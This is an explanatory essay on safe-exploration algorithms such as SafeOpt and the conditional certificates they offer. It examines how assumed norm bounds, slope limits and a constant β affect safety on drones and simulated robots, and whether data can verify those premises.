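# Safety certificates that hold only under assumptions: what safe exploration teaches about provable AI safety

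## What does a safe-exploration certificate promise, and under which premises?

Safe exploration is a branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial when some trials would do damage. A safe-exploration algorithm tries options one at a time and measures their outcomes. It must avoid every option whose outcome would fall below a fixed safety threshold, without knowing at the start which options those are. Some of these algorithms come with a mathematical proof that they will avoid the dangerous options with high probability. The proof depends on premises that it does not itself establish, mainly that the unknown system is smooth, so that similar options have similar outcomes. A proved statement of the form "if these premises hold, the system is safe with at least this probability" is a conditional certificate. Several research programmes hope to obtain such certificates for general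 AI systems. Safe exploration is a much smaller problem, and its theory is complete enough that one can list every premise and see where the proof uses it.

### Tuning a drone without crashing it

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) had an algorithm tune the position controller of a small quadrotor drone. The controller multiplies the drone's position error and its speed each by a number (a "gain"), then adds the results to get the desired tilt angle. With good gains the drone flies quickly and smoothly to its target, but bad gains make it unstable. In each trial the algorithm chose a pair of gains, the drone flew one metre to the side, and a formula scored the first five seconds. The researchers used a grid of 10,000 gain pairs ranging from −0.6 to 0.1, deliberately including positive gains, which are certain to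 cause a crash.

Engineers mostly do this kind of tuning by hand. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, describe it as a recurring task in control engineering in which every trial takes time and wears the machine. Standard optimization algorithms can reduce the number of trials, but they move toward the settings whose results are most uncertain. On the drone, such an algorithm would have started with the gains (0.1, 0.1), and the first flight would have been unstable.

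Each option x (here a pair of gains) has a true score f(x), where the function f is fixed but unknown. An option is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. A trial of x yields a measurement y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise. On the drone, the noise came mostly from small differences in the starting position. The user has to supply a safe seed set S₀ of options known to be safe before learning starts, because otherwise no first trial would be defensible. Berkenkamp and colleagues started from the single pair (−0.4, −0.4), with which the drone flew badly but stayed in the air.

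The threshold h is a proxy for what the engineer cares about, that the drone won't break, which nobody measures directly. The researchers reasoned that an unstable controller scores much worse than a stable one over a long enough flight, so requiring a minimum score should exclude unstable controllers. This is plausible for a drone, but any certificate that f(x) ≥ h supports a claim of safety only as far as the score tracks safety.

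### Guessing the score of an untried setting

Thirty flights on a grid of 10,000 settings leave at least 9,970 untried. To draw any conclusion about those, we have to assume that the values of f at neighbouring settings are related. A kernel k(x, x′) expresses this assumption by specifying how strongly the values at x and x′ are related. The drone experiment used a Matérn kernel, a common type in which the relation weakens with distance at a rate set by a length-scale. The researchers chose a length-scale of 0.05, which gives a correlation of about 0.48 between the values at two settings 0.05 apart, and about 0.14 when the settings are 0.1 apart.

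A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that combines the kernel with the measurements and gives, for every untried option, a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). Both have closed formulas:

μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₓ

Here y is the list of scores measured so far, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of tried options, kₓ lists the kernel values between x and each tried option, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the user enters into the model. σ(x) is small near a tried option and returns to the value it had before any data when x is far from all of them.

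The second formula contains no y, so the uncertainty depends on the kernel, λ and where the trials took place, but not on the measured scores. As long as the kernel stays fixed, surprising scores change the prediction but not the stated uncertainty, which is the same whether the scores form a gentle slope or jump about wildly. The limit on how rough f may be therefore has to come from elsewhere, and in this theory the user supplies it.

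### Two ways to say "smooth enough"

The simpler of the two is a limit on slope. The Lipschitz constant L is the steepest rate at which f can change, so that for any two options a distance d(x, x′) apart,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

If L = 2, then a setting 0.1 away from a known one can score at most 0.2 lower.

The other is less intuitive. Every kernel has its own set of functions, called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is roughly everything that can be built by adding weighted copies of the kernel. Each function f in the set has an RKHS norm, written ‖f‖, which measures how complex the function is relative to that kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) mention in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, for many common kernels, the norm can be read as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation.

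Suppose there are only two options, each with kernel value 1 to itself and 0.9 to the other. If f equals 1 at both, its RKHS norm is about 1.03. If f equals 1 at one and −1 at the other, its values are just as large, but its norm is about 4.47 because f reverses between two options that the kernel treats as nearly the same. If the kernel value between the options is 0.1 instead, the same reversing function has a norm of about 1.49. An RKHS norm can therefore be interpreted only if the kernel is known, and a figure such as "norm at most 10" does not translate directly into metres, seconds or volts.

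For a finite set of options, the formula ‖f‖² = fᵀK⁻¹f gives the norm exactly, where f now stands for the list of the function's values at all the options and K for the kernel table over all of them. Using the formula requires knowing f at every option, which is what the search is meant to find out. The user of a safe-exploration algorithm must instead assert a norm bound B, such that ‖f‖ ≤ B.

Whether f has a finite norm is a separate question from whether anyone knows an upper bound on that norm. The paper that introduced the SafeOpt algorithm notes that every function on a finite set of options has a finite norm if the kernel is universal, as many standard kernels are. On a continuous range of options, a kernel of the right type with the wrong length-scale can leave f outside its RKHS. Fiedler and colleagues still regard the assumption of membership as harmless in most cases. But they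 call the need for a known numerical bound a severe limitation, because they see no way at present to derive one from what engineers ordinarily know about their machines.

### SafeOpt, one round at a time

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced that algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One intended use was electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where some electrode settings help the patient and others cause pain. Like the drone example, their problem has a finite set of options, an unknown f, a threshold h, a seed set and noisy measurements.

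At the start of each round, SafeOpt computes a confidence interval for every option x, from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where μ(x) is the GP's prediction, σ(x) is its uncertainty, and β is the confidence multiplier. It then intersects this interval with those from all earlier rounds, so the lower end ℓ(x) never falls and the upper end u(x) never rises. For seed options, the lower end starts at h because SafeOpt relies on the user's claim that they are safe.

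Next comes the safe set. An option x′ enters it if there is an option x, already in the safe set, for which

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The point x certifies x′ if the worst score in the band at x, minus the largest drop that the slope limit allows between x and x′, still meets the threshold. If ℓ(x) is 0.6 above the threshold and L = 2, then x certifies everything within a distance of 0.3.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt identifies two kinds of useful option, expanders and maximizers. An option x is an expander if it might enlarge the safe set, meaning that the rule above would admit at least one new option if the true score at x were as high as u(x). It is a maximizer if it might be the best option, meaning that its upper bound u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. SafeOpt then tries the expander or maximizer with the widest band, updates the GP with the measurement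 from the drone (or the patient), and repeats the process.

An error in the choice of expanders or maximizers wastes trials and does no other harm. Safety depends on the lower bound and on the slope limit alone, and the argument for it fits on one line. Suppose that the band contains f at every option in every round. Then for any x′ that some x certifies,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

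The first step uses the slope limit, the second uses the band, and the third is the rule for entering the safe set. The difficult part is justifying the assumptions behind these steps.

Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that admits an option if its own lower bound meets the threshold, ℓ(x′) ≥ h, without relying on a neighbour. This test can also replace the slope rule entirely. The drone experiment used it that way to avoid having to set L. In a longer follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) note that a wrong L makes the method either too cautious or unsafe. They prove that the variant without L is still safe whenever the band is valid, but it becomes hard to prove that it explores everything it could. Dropping L removes one premise, so the safety guarantee depends entirely on the others.

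### How wide the band has to be

The remaining task is to choose β large enough for the band to contain f. The sharpest of the formulas that Fiedler and colleagues discuss is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

B is the norm bound. The noise must be sub-Gaussian with parameter R, which means that large errors are no more likely than under a bell curve with standard deviation R. Noise bounded between −R and R qualifies. The matrix K and the number λ are the same as in the GP formulas, and δ is the failure probability that the user is willing to accept when all the premises are true.

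The determinant, det, reduces a matrix to one number, and half of ln det(I + K/λ) is how much information the trials can carry about f. This quantity grows much more when trials are spread out than when they repeat each other. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, ln det(I + K/λ) is about 41.5 for nine trials far apart and 6.8 for nine repeats of one trial. More varied trials therefore raise β, but they also lower σ, usually by more, so the band tends to narrow.

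The formula has two terms because the GP's prediction can differ from f(x) for two reasons. The first is that the GP has to interpolate between trials, where a rough f can differ from the prediction even if the measurements are perfect. A short calculation in the RKHS shows that this error is at most ‖f‖ · σ(x), but ‖f‖ is unknown, so the formula uses B instead. The second reason is noise in the scores. This error is random, and the second term of β bounds it with probability at least 1 − δ for all options and rounds together, however long the run.

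B and the noise term are both worst-case allowances, but only the noise term has a probability attached. Neither depends on the measured scores, because K is computed from the trial locations and the user supplies B, R, λ and δ.

The formula displayed by Fiedler and colleagues has a misprint. It omits the square root of the determinant, which doubles the ln det term, although the next line of their paper has it right. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) independently prove the underlying inequality in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, and their theorem confirms the root. The misprint would only make the band wider than necessary.

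The original SafeOpt paper used a far wider band. Its uncertainty factor is the square root of 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where t counts the rounds and γ is the largest amount of information that t trials could provide. In that paper B bounds the squared norm, so a B of 100 there corresponds to a B of 10 in the newer formula. For nine trials with γ = 20, δ = 0.01 and a norm bound of 10, the older factor is more than 1,300, while the newer one is about 17. A band 1,300 uncertainties wide would hardly ever let SafeOpt certify a new option, which partly explains why people who implemented the algorithm used something else.

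### The theorem and its premises

Put together, these pieces make an implication. On the "if" side stand five premises:

1. f is one fixed function in the RKHS of the chosen kernel.
2. Its norm is at most B.
3. L is valid: f is nowhere steeper than L.
4. The noise averages zero, whatever happened in earlier trials, and is sub-Gaussian with a known R.
5. Every option in the seed set is safe.

If the premises hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every option that SafeOpt tries, from the first trial to the last, satisfies f(x) ≥ h.

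The first premise requires the kernel to be fixed before the search starts. Practitioners who fit GPs to data usually re-estimate the length-scale as they go. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately did not, because the band loses its guarantee if the kernel is fitted to data that the algorithm itself chose to collect.

The theorem also guarantees that, after a finite number of trials, SafeOpt finds an option within a small margin of the best one it can safely reach. If the best gains lie beyond a region of crashes, no sequence of certified steps leads to them, and SafeOpt is limited to options on the near side. Without a guarantee of this kind, the safety claim would mean little, since an algorithm that repeats its seed option forever is also safe. For the same reason, a user cannot simply play safe by choosing an enormous B. The band would then be so wide that no new option would ever qualify,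 and the search would never move beyond its starting point.

The probability 1 − δ refers only to the measurement noise. If the five premises are true and δ = 0.01, and the same drone repeats the whole tuning procedure a thousand times with the same f but fresh measurement errors, one should expect at most ten of those runs to contain an unsafe trial. Although the algorithm uses a GP, which is a probability distribution over functions, the theorem does not require that f was drawn from it. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that an adversary could pick f, as long as its norm stays within the bound.

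So δ does not account for the possibility that B is too small, that L is wrong, or that a sensor occasionally produces an error far larger than R permits. A user who is unsure about B cannot compensate by choosing a smaller δ. If a premise is false, the theorem gives no bound on the failure probability, not even one higher than δ. The system may still be safe, but its safety is unproven.

Some of the five premises are easier to justify than others. A safe starting point often comes from simulation or from experience with the machine, and an engineer who knows the sensors can usually say something about R. A slope limit at least has a physical meaning. The norm bound is the hardest to justify, and whether measurements could ever confirm it is a separate problem.

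### One option, three verdicts

The following example shows how much depends on B. Take h = 0 and an option for which the GP predicts a score of 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Let R/√λ = 1, ln det(I + K/λ) = 40 and δ = 0.01. Nine well-separated trials would give a log determinant of about 40. The noise term is then √(40 + 9.2), or about 7.0. Suppose we run the variant of SafeOpt in which an option can qualify by its own lower bound and then be used to certify its neighbours through the slope rule with L = 2.

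| Choice of multiplier | β | Lower bound | Verdict | Neighbours also certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with B = 10 | 17.0 | −0.20 | not certified | none |
| Formula with B = 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.55 | certified | all within about 0.27 |
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2.0 | 1.30 | certified | all within 0.65 |

Every row uses the same data, kernel, GP and measured scores. The first two rows also use the same algebra, so the user who asserted B = 2.5 holds a certificate as rigorous in form as the user who asserted B = 10. The verdict changes at a norm bound of about 8. If the true norm is 2, both users' bounds hold, and the more cautious user has merely held back from a good setting. If the true norm is 6, the certificate with B = 2.5 is void, and the proof no longer gives a reason to believe the setting is safe. The setting may still be safe, since the GP predicts 1.5 for it.

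A stricter δ would do little to protect the user who set B too low, because the result depends far more on the asserted norm B than on δ. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises β by about 0.6 and lowers the bound from 0.55 to 0.49. To widen the band as much as raising B from 2.5 to 10 does, the user would have to demand a failure probability of about 10⁻³⁷.

The third row uses β = 2, a rule of thumb from ordinary statistics, where two standard deviations cover about 95 percent of a bell curve. In this example, the formula cannot give that value under any norm bound, even B = 0, because the noise term alone is 7.0. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that a constant β roughly corresponds to limiting the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run.

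The drone experiment nevertheless used β = 2 and no Lipschitz constant. The algorithm completed its 30 flights, found gains that gave a fast and smooth response, and never tried a setting that scored below the threshold. That is good evidence about this drone with this kernel, whose length-scale the researchers had set cautiously, but the theorem doesn't cover the experiment because the proof uses a different confidence band. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid β (constants of 2, 3 and 4 were common), and in their simulations, setting β this way led to unsafe trials.

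## What happens when a premise is false?

The theorem gives no bound once a premise is false, so only experiments can show how often the search then becomes unsafe. These experiments need functions whose true norm is known. Fiedler and colleagues therefore generated artificial functions with a norm they chose, so that they could make one premise false at a time and count the unsafe trials.

### How often the function leaves the band

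They first tested the band alone, on 100 random functions of one variable. They generated these with the squared exponential kernel, a common kernel whose functions are very smooth, and gave each an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 100 randomly placed measurements and Gaussian noise of variance 0.01. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel to every data set and checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed inside the band with β = 2.

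On average, the function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. SafeOpt needs the band to contain the function at every option at once. The 95 percent behind the rule of thumb applies only to a single point, so it does not imply that the function would leave the band in only about 500 data sets.

The standard deviation of the count was 3,882, which is larger than the average. If every function had either always stayed inside the band or always left it, the same average would have given a standard deviation of about 4,450. The actual figure is close to that, so some functions must have left the band in most of their data sets while many others rarely did. An engineer has only one machine, with one f, and doesn't know which kind of function f is. If f is the kind that usually leaves the band, it will probably do so again when the same machine is measured afresh.

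### From a narrow band to an unsafe trial

A function can leave the band without causing an accident. It may rise above the upper end, which does no harm, or dip below the lower end somewhere the search never goes. To count accidents, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that much of the range was unsafe, and set the slope limit L 10 percent above the steepest slope they found.

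On the function that fared worst, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 contained an unsafe trial. None did when β was set by the proved formula, using the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01. The researchers then kept the formula and δ but entered a norm bound, B, of 2.5. Of the 10,000 runs, 1,338 contained an unsafe trial. That is 13 percent, while the certificate allows at most 1 percent. B was the only false premise, since the kernel was correct, the slope limit was generous and the starting points were safe.

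The option from the previous section's example shows how this happens. It has a predicted score of 1.5, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a threshold of 0. If the true norm is 10, interpolation alone can put the true score 1.0 below the prediction, and noise can lower it by another 0.7. With B = 2.5, the formula allows only 0.25 for interpolation and gives a lower bound of 0.55. Suppose the true score is 0.2, so the option is safe to try. SafeOpt still calculates from 0.55, and with L = 2 it certifies every option within a distance of about 0.27. But a function that starts at 0.2 and falls as steeply as L permits would reach the threshold at a distance of 0.1, so the options SafeOpt certifies beyond that distance may be unsafe.

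Later measurements do not correct the error. SafeOpt never lowers a lower bound, so one that was too high in round 3 is still used in round 20, and an option that has entered the safe set stays there. The certificate's 99 percent figure also stays the same, even after a crash, because the algorithm never recomputes δ.

### Why users drift towards low values

The function with 1,338 unsafe runs was the worst of the 100. The results for the whole collection look much milder, and they also show the drawback of using the correct norm. The last column of the figures below, from Fiedler and colleagues, shows how far the search progressed from the safety threshold (0 percent) toward the function's true maximum (100 percent).

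| Setting | Runs that could not start exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average rate of unsafe runs across the 100 functions is below the 1 percent that δ allows. But the theorem's limit applies to each function separately, so a low average doesn't show that the certificate holds. The 100 rates add up to about 86 percentage points and none exceeds 13.38, so at least seven functions must have had unsafe runs.

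With the correct norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although δ allowed up to 10,000 unsafe runs. The formula covers the worst function and the worst noise occurring together, and most cases are not that bad. This slack is one reason why a false premise so often doesn't lead to an unsafe run.

Avoiding too low a figure for the norm also makes it harder to start exploring. Even a user who somehow knew the norm exactly could not start in 30 percent of the runs, and one who doubled the figure to be safe could not start in 68 percent. A user whose figure was four times too low could start in 97 percent of the runs and found better settings.

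If B is too high, the engineer learns it almost at once, because the algorithm certifies nothing new. There is no sign that B is too low until an unsafe trial happens, and on average fewer than one run in a hundred had one. The obvious remedy for a stuck search is to lower B until the algorithm certifies something new, but its doing so is no evidence that the lower value is correct.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why the correct norm can look absurdly high. A controlled system settles down if its distance from the target is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step, but with a factor of 1.0001 the distance grows exponentially, so a tiny change in one parameter has a drastic effect on the score. The roughest part of f therefore tends to lie where the system is unstable. A valid B has to cover that region too, which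 widens the band everywhere, including the calm region where the search takes place.

### A second test, and six simulated robots

Tokmak and colleagues tested the effects of underestimating and overestimating the norm on a function they constructed, whose true norm was 5. With an assumed norm of 1, SafeOpt made unsafe trials. With an assumed norm of 25, it stayed safe but did not find the optimum in the trials available. In another of their examples, a fivefold overestimate left the algorithm unable to certify any option, so the search could not start.

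In their formulation, a wrong B does damage twice, because it also replaces the slope limit L. The largest drop that the algorithm allows for between options x and x′ is

B · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

They used a Matérn kernel with length-scale 0.1 on the range from 0 to 1. For two options 0.01 apart, the square root is about 0.16, and the permitted drop is B times that: 0.16 with B = 1, about 0.8 with the true norm of 5, and 4.1 with B = 25. With B = 1, the algorithm therefore allows for only a fifth of the drop that the function may really have. Under this kernel, a function of norm 5 can never take a value above 5. With B = 25 and a threshold of 0, an option would therefore need a score of about 4.1, close to the maximum, before it could certify a neighbour 0.01 away.

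They then ran tests on six simulated machines commonly used in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), including a cart that balances a pole, a lunar lander and a four-legged "ant". They trained a controller for each machine, then altered the physics to imitate the move from simulation to reality. The lander now faced a wind of 3 metres per second, and the pole grew from 0.6 to 0.8. SafeOpt had to improve each trained controller by adding a constant to each of its commands. A run counted as unsafe if the lander tipped over or crashed, or if the cart dropped the pole.

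Unsafe trials were frequent when the assumed norm was small, while a large norm mostly kept the search close to its starting point or stopped it early. On the two machines with the most commands (six and eight), the search made no noticeable progress even with the small norm. The grid for the ant had only five values per command, and neighbouring options were too far apart for one to certify the other.

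Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm, which estimates the norm from data, stayed safe and improved the score on all six. The comparison between methods is a little lopsided, since SafeOpt ran with one low guess and one high guess. But it does show what bad guesses do, and it agrees with the results of Fiedler and colleagues on tasks that look more like engineering.

### How β = 2 became normal

Implementers had two practical reasons to ignore the proved β. The original formula gave a very wide band, and an improved version from 2017 can be difficult to evaluate, as Fiedler and colleagues recount, because it contains the largest amount of information that any set of trials could provide. Implementers therefore chose a value for β themselves. The drone experiment used 2. *GoSafe* (2021), a method that lets a robot explore more widely because a backup controller can step in, used 3, and a later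 variant for machines with many parameters used 4.

Fiedler and colleagues trace the computable formula in the previous section to results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis, which predates SafeOpt by two years but which few people in machine learning had picked up. The formula would have solved only half of the problem, because it still needs the norm bound B. Setting β to a constant spares the user from stating that bound, which would have been the hardest premise to defend.

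*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most practical applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, and that this often invalidates the guarantee. Newer theory hasn't removed the difficulty either. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) presents a new safe algorithm but still assumes that the RKHS norm is known.

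In such a case, nobody has proved anything about the program on the robot, even though a paper on a "provably safe" algorithm typically presents its theorem and its robot experiment under the same algorithm's name. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the robot completed its trials without a fall, though someone who has read of safety guarantees in the abstract will naturally assume that it does.

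Fiedler and colleagues consider two ways an engineer might try to choose a good value for the constant β. The first is to adjust β by trial and error until violations stop, but this involves unsafe trials, which the method was meant to prevent. The second is to reuse a value that worked on earlier machines. This is sensible, but they would call the result cautious optimization and keep the word "safe" for methods that meet the original, strict requirement.

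*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a more systematic version of the first approach. The user sets an acceptable rate of violations, and the algorithm makes the safe set more conservative when the observed rate rises above it. The drawback is that the algorithm learns from violations. At an acceptable rate of 10 percent, three unsafe flights out of 30 would meet the target. That may be fine if "unsafe" means an uncomfortable ride, but not if it means a crash that breaks the drone.

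### What a clean record on real robots is worth

The argument for the rule of thumb is that it works in practice. The drone completed its flights without an unsafe trial. *GoSafe* succeeded in its hardware experiments, and *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2023) reports safe tuning of a walking robot for several gaits, in simulation and on hardware. The 2026 review adds rotating drives and pendulums. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant β can be a useful heuristic. Their critique comes from within the field, as one of them, Sebastian Trimpe, also co-wrote *GoSafe*.

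Another reason β = 2 may be less reckless than it looks is that most applications combine it with a rough kernel and a short length-scale, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. A short length-scale makes the uncertainty σ grow quickly with distance from the last trial, so the band βσ can be wide even though β is small. Whether it is wide enough depends on the length-scale, and the review says it is not always clear how to choose one for an unknown system. It cites Wischnewski and colleagues (2019), who had safety violations because their GP settings were wrong.

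The failure rates from the simulations do not carry over to robots. The functions were synthetic, and the researchers chose the norm of 10. One of their two ways of generating functions gives bumpier curves, which are more likely to leave the band, and real machines may well be smoother than that. However, the simulations also used the correct kernel and a valid slope limit, neither of which is given for a real machine. The experiments show that a false norm bound or a constant β can cause frequent violations under otherwise favourable conditions, but not how often this happens in a laboratory.

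The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The certificate covers whole tuning runs, and 30 flights on one drone count as one run. Even on the worst function in the simulations, 71 percent of runs with β = 2 were clean. At the average failure rate of 3.95 percent, twenty projects with one run each would have about a 45 percent chance of all being clean. One would therefore expect roughly this record on robots whether or not the rule of thumb has a serious weakness on some machines.

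Published successes support the more modest claim that this kind of search avoids many crashes that an ordinary optimizer would cause. Establishing the theorem's 99 percent figure from experience alone would take far more evidence. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, an engineer would need 299 complete tuning runs in a row on the same machine without a single unsafe trial.

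## Can data show that the premises hold?

Few engineers can carry out 299 tuning runs to establish a failure rate. Checking the premises seems to take less work, and measurements help with some of them. A few flights with the seed gains show whether those gains score above the threshold, and the spread of the scores gives a fair estimate of the noise, at least at that setting. The norm bound and the slope limit are harder to check because they apply to every option on the grid, including the thousands that nobody has tried.

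### A lower limit on the norm

Suppose for now that measurements are free of noise. Many functions in the RKHS pass through the measured scores, and exactly one of them has the smallest norm. Call it s, the smoothest function through the data. Its norm is

‖s‖ = √(yᵀ K⁻¹ y),

where y lists the measured scores and K is the kernel table of the tried options. The true function f passes through the same scores, so its norm is at least ‖s‖. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, use this quantity as a lower estimate of the true norm and show that new measurements can only raise it.

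Data can therefore refute a norm bound. For example, the two options from the first section have a kernel value of 0.9 between them. If f is 1 at one and −1 at the other, then ‖s‖, the lower limit on the norm of f, is 4.47, and a user who asserted B = 4 was wrong, whatever f does elsewhere. SafeOpt does not check for this, although the check would be very easy to add. If the lower limit exceeded B during operation, that would be a good reason to stop.

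The lower limit can also come close to the true norm. Scharnhorst and colleagues built a function from 25 kernels and sampled it at 80 random places. After about 40 samples the limit had nearly reached the full norm, and samples at the peaks and valleys alone would have given more than 90 percent of it. But they knew the norm because they had built the function. An engineer who sees the limit level off cannot tell whether it has reached the true norm or f does something unexpected between trials.

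### A dip that leaves no trace

Suppose that f follows s except around one untried option x*, where it dips by an amount a. The dip is zero at every tried option, so it changes no measurement. Among all functions that are zero at the tried options and equal −a at x*, the smoothest has norm a/P(x*), where P(x*) is the remaining uncertainty at x*, or the GP's σ(x*) with λ set to zero. Close to a tried option, P is small, so a dip there has to be abrupt and adds a lot to the norm of f. Far from all tried options, P is about 1 for the usual kernels, so the dip's norm is only slightly more than a.

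The two norms combine as squares. The function s is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the tried options, and in an RKHS the inner product of a function with the kernel centred on x is the function's value at x. The dip's value is zero at all the tried options, so its inner product with s is zero too. The two functions are at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + (a / P(x*))².

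If the least norm is 4 and P(x*) = 0.3, a dip of 1.0 contributes a norm of 1.0/0.3, or about 3.33, and raises the total norm to √(16 + 11.1), or about 5.2. A user who asserts B = 5 rules out this dip, because the deepest dip that bound allows is 0.3 · √(25 − 16) = 0.9. If s predicts a score of 0.95 above the threshold at x*, this user can certify x* with 0.05 to spare. But if f has the dip, trying x* gives a score 0.05 below the threshold. The functions with and without the dip have identical scores at every option tried so far, so only the user's assertion of B = 5 excludes the dip.

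SafeOpt's band is wider, because it allows B · P = 1.5 and ignores how much of the norm bound is already needed to fit the data. A dip of 1.6, with a total norm of 6.7, falls outside it in the same way. If B is raised to 20, a deeper dip still falls outside the band. Scharnhorst and colleagues state the general result that, for any proposed limit on f at an untried option and any number of samples, some function in the RKHS fits all the data and exceeds that limit by any chosen amount.

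More data do make the verdict depend less on B. With P(x*) = 0.3, the option x* qualifies only if the user asserts a B of at most 5.1. If nearby trials bring P(x*) down to 0.03 and ‖s‖ stays at 4, x* qualifies for any B up to about 32. The user still has to assert a B, but a much weaker claim is enough.

In safe exploration, though, settling the matter would require trying x*, and we don't know whether x* is safe to try. Fiedler and colleagues raise this objection to estimating a Lipschitz constant from data, because the queries made for the estimate must themselves be safe. A search that works as intended also collects no data beyond the edge of stability, where f tends to be roughest.

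### Slopes, noise and a theorem from statistics

Lipschitz constants have the same problem. The steepest slope between any two tried options gives only a lower limit on the constant L. If two settings 0.1 apart both score 0.5, the slope between them is zero. A user who asserts L = 2 allows for a drop of at most 0.1 between them, but the scores are also consistent with a notch halfway between them that reaches −0.1, which needs a slope of 12. *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (2020) makes the general point that no guarantee of any form is possible without some assumption about the unknown function.

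Noise makes even refutation harder. A function that fits noisy scores exactly also fits their errors, which make it rougher, so its norm is too high to serve as a lower limit. The test must instead use the smoothest function that passes within the noise allowance of every score. If that function's norm exceeds B, then either B or the noise allowance is wrong, but the calculation does not show which. For example, one faulty sensor reading can push the norm above B even when B is correct.

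*Nonparametric Regression, Confidence Regions and Regularization* (2007) gives an example in which the lower limit on roughness falls well below the true value. The true function is sin(4πt), with noise as large as the signal, and roughness is measured by the largest second derivative, which is (4π)², or 157.9. The smallest value compatible with the data was 115.0, and a faster approximate calculation gave 104.5. A user who had asserted a maximum of 120 would have passed the check, although 120 is about a quarter too low.

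Economists face the same problem when they estimate a policy's effect by comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off. *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) explains that data cannot consistently estimate the smoothness constant in such a study, but can give a lower bound on it. To find this bound, the method averages the data in each of three neighbouring intervals and checks how far the middle average lies from a straight line between the outer two. The choice of constant can decide the result. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) reanalyses a study which had found that helping US counties apply for funds from Head Start, a preschool programme, had a large effect on child mortality. The uncertainty is much larger than originally reported, unless one assumes that the underlying curve is almost a straight line.

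Estimating the function's roughness from the data and adjusting the band to match may not remove the need to assume a bound. Statisticians call a confidence interval honest if it contains the truth at the promised rate for every function under consideration. *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (2016) describes Low's 1997 theorem that, when estimating a probability density at a point, honest intervals whose length varies with the data cannot be shorter, on average, than fixed intervals wide enough for the roughest density allowed. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) calls the impossibility of learning the bound from the data fundamental. These theorems concern other classes of functions than SafeOpt's, but they suggest that a band that must remain valid for functions of norm 10 cannot become much narrower just because f has norm 2.

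One known way around the theorem is to consider fewer functions. A function is self-similar, roughly, if its roughness at coarse scales indicates its roughness at fine scales. For such functions, *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) constructs honest bands that need no bound on the norm but do need a constant that measures how self-similar the function is. In *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, Armstrong (2018) proves that the user has to specify this constant and that it continues to affect the band no matter how much data is collected. Self-similarity may be a reasonable assumption for many natural signals. It is harder to justify for a controller, whose performance can change gently over a wide range of gains and then collapse within a narrow one.

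### Upper limits from a formula, an expert or random functions

Engineers often know roughly how large a score can get, so a norm bound based on the function's largest value would be convenient. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) includes a false proposition that the norm is at most the largest absolute value of f divided by the square root of the smallest kernel value. For the two options with kernel value 0.9 and scores of 1 and −1, this gives a limit of 1.05, but the reversal makes the norm 4.47. The paper's verification method is still usable with a valid norm bound from another source.

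Scharnhorst and colleagues more modestly suggest multiplying the lower limit by a safety factor based on expert knowledge, and they say plainly that this offers no hard guarantee. In the example with the dip, a factor of 1.25 turns 4 into 5 and misses the dip, while 1.5 gives 6 and covers it. The expert now has to judge how much of the norm the data have missed, relative to how much they have revealed.

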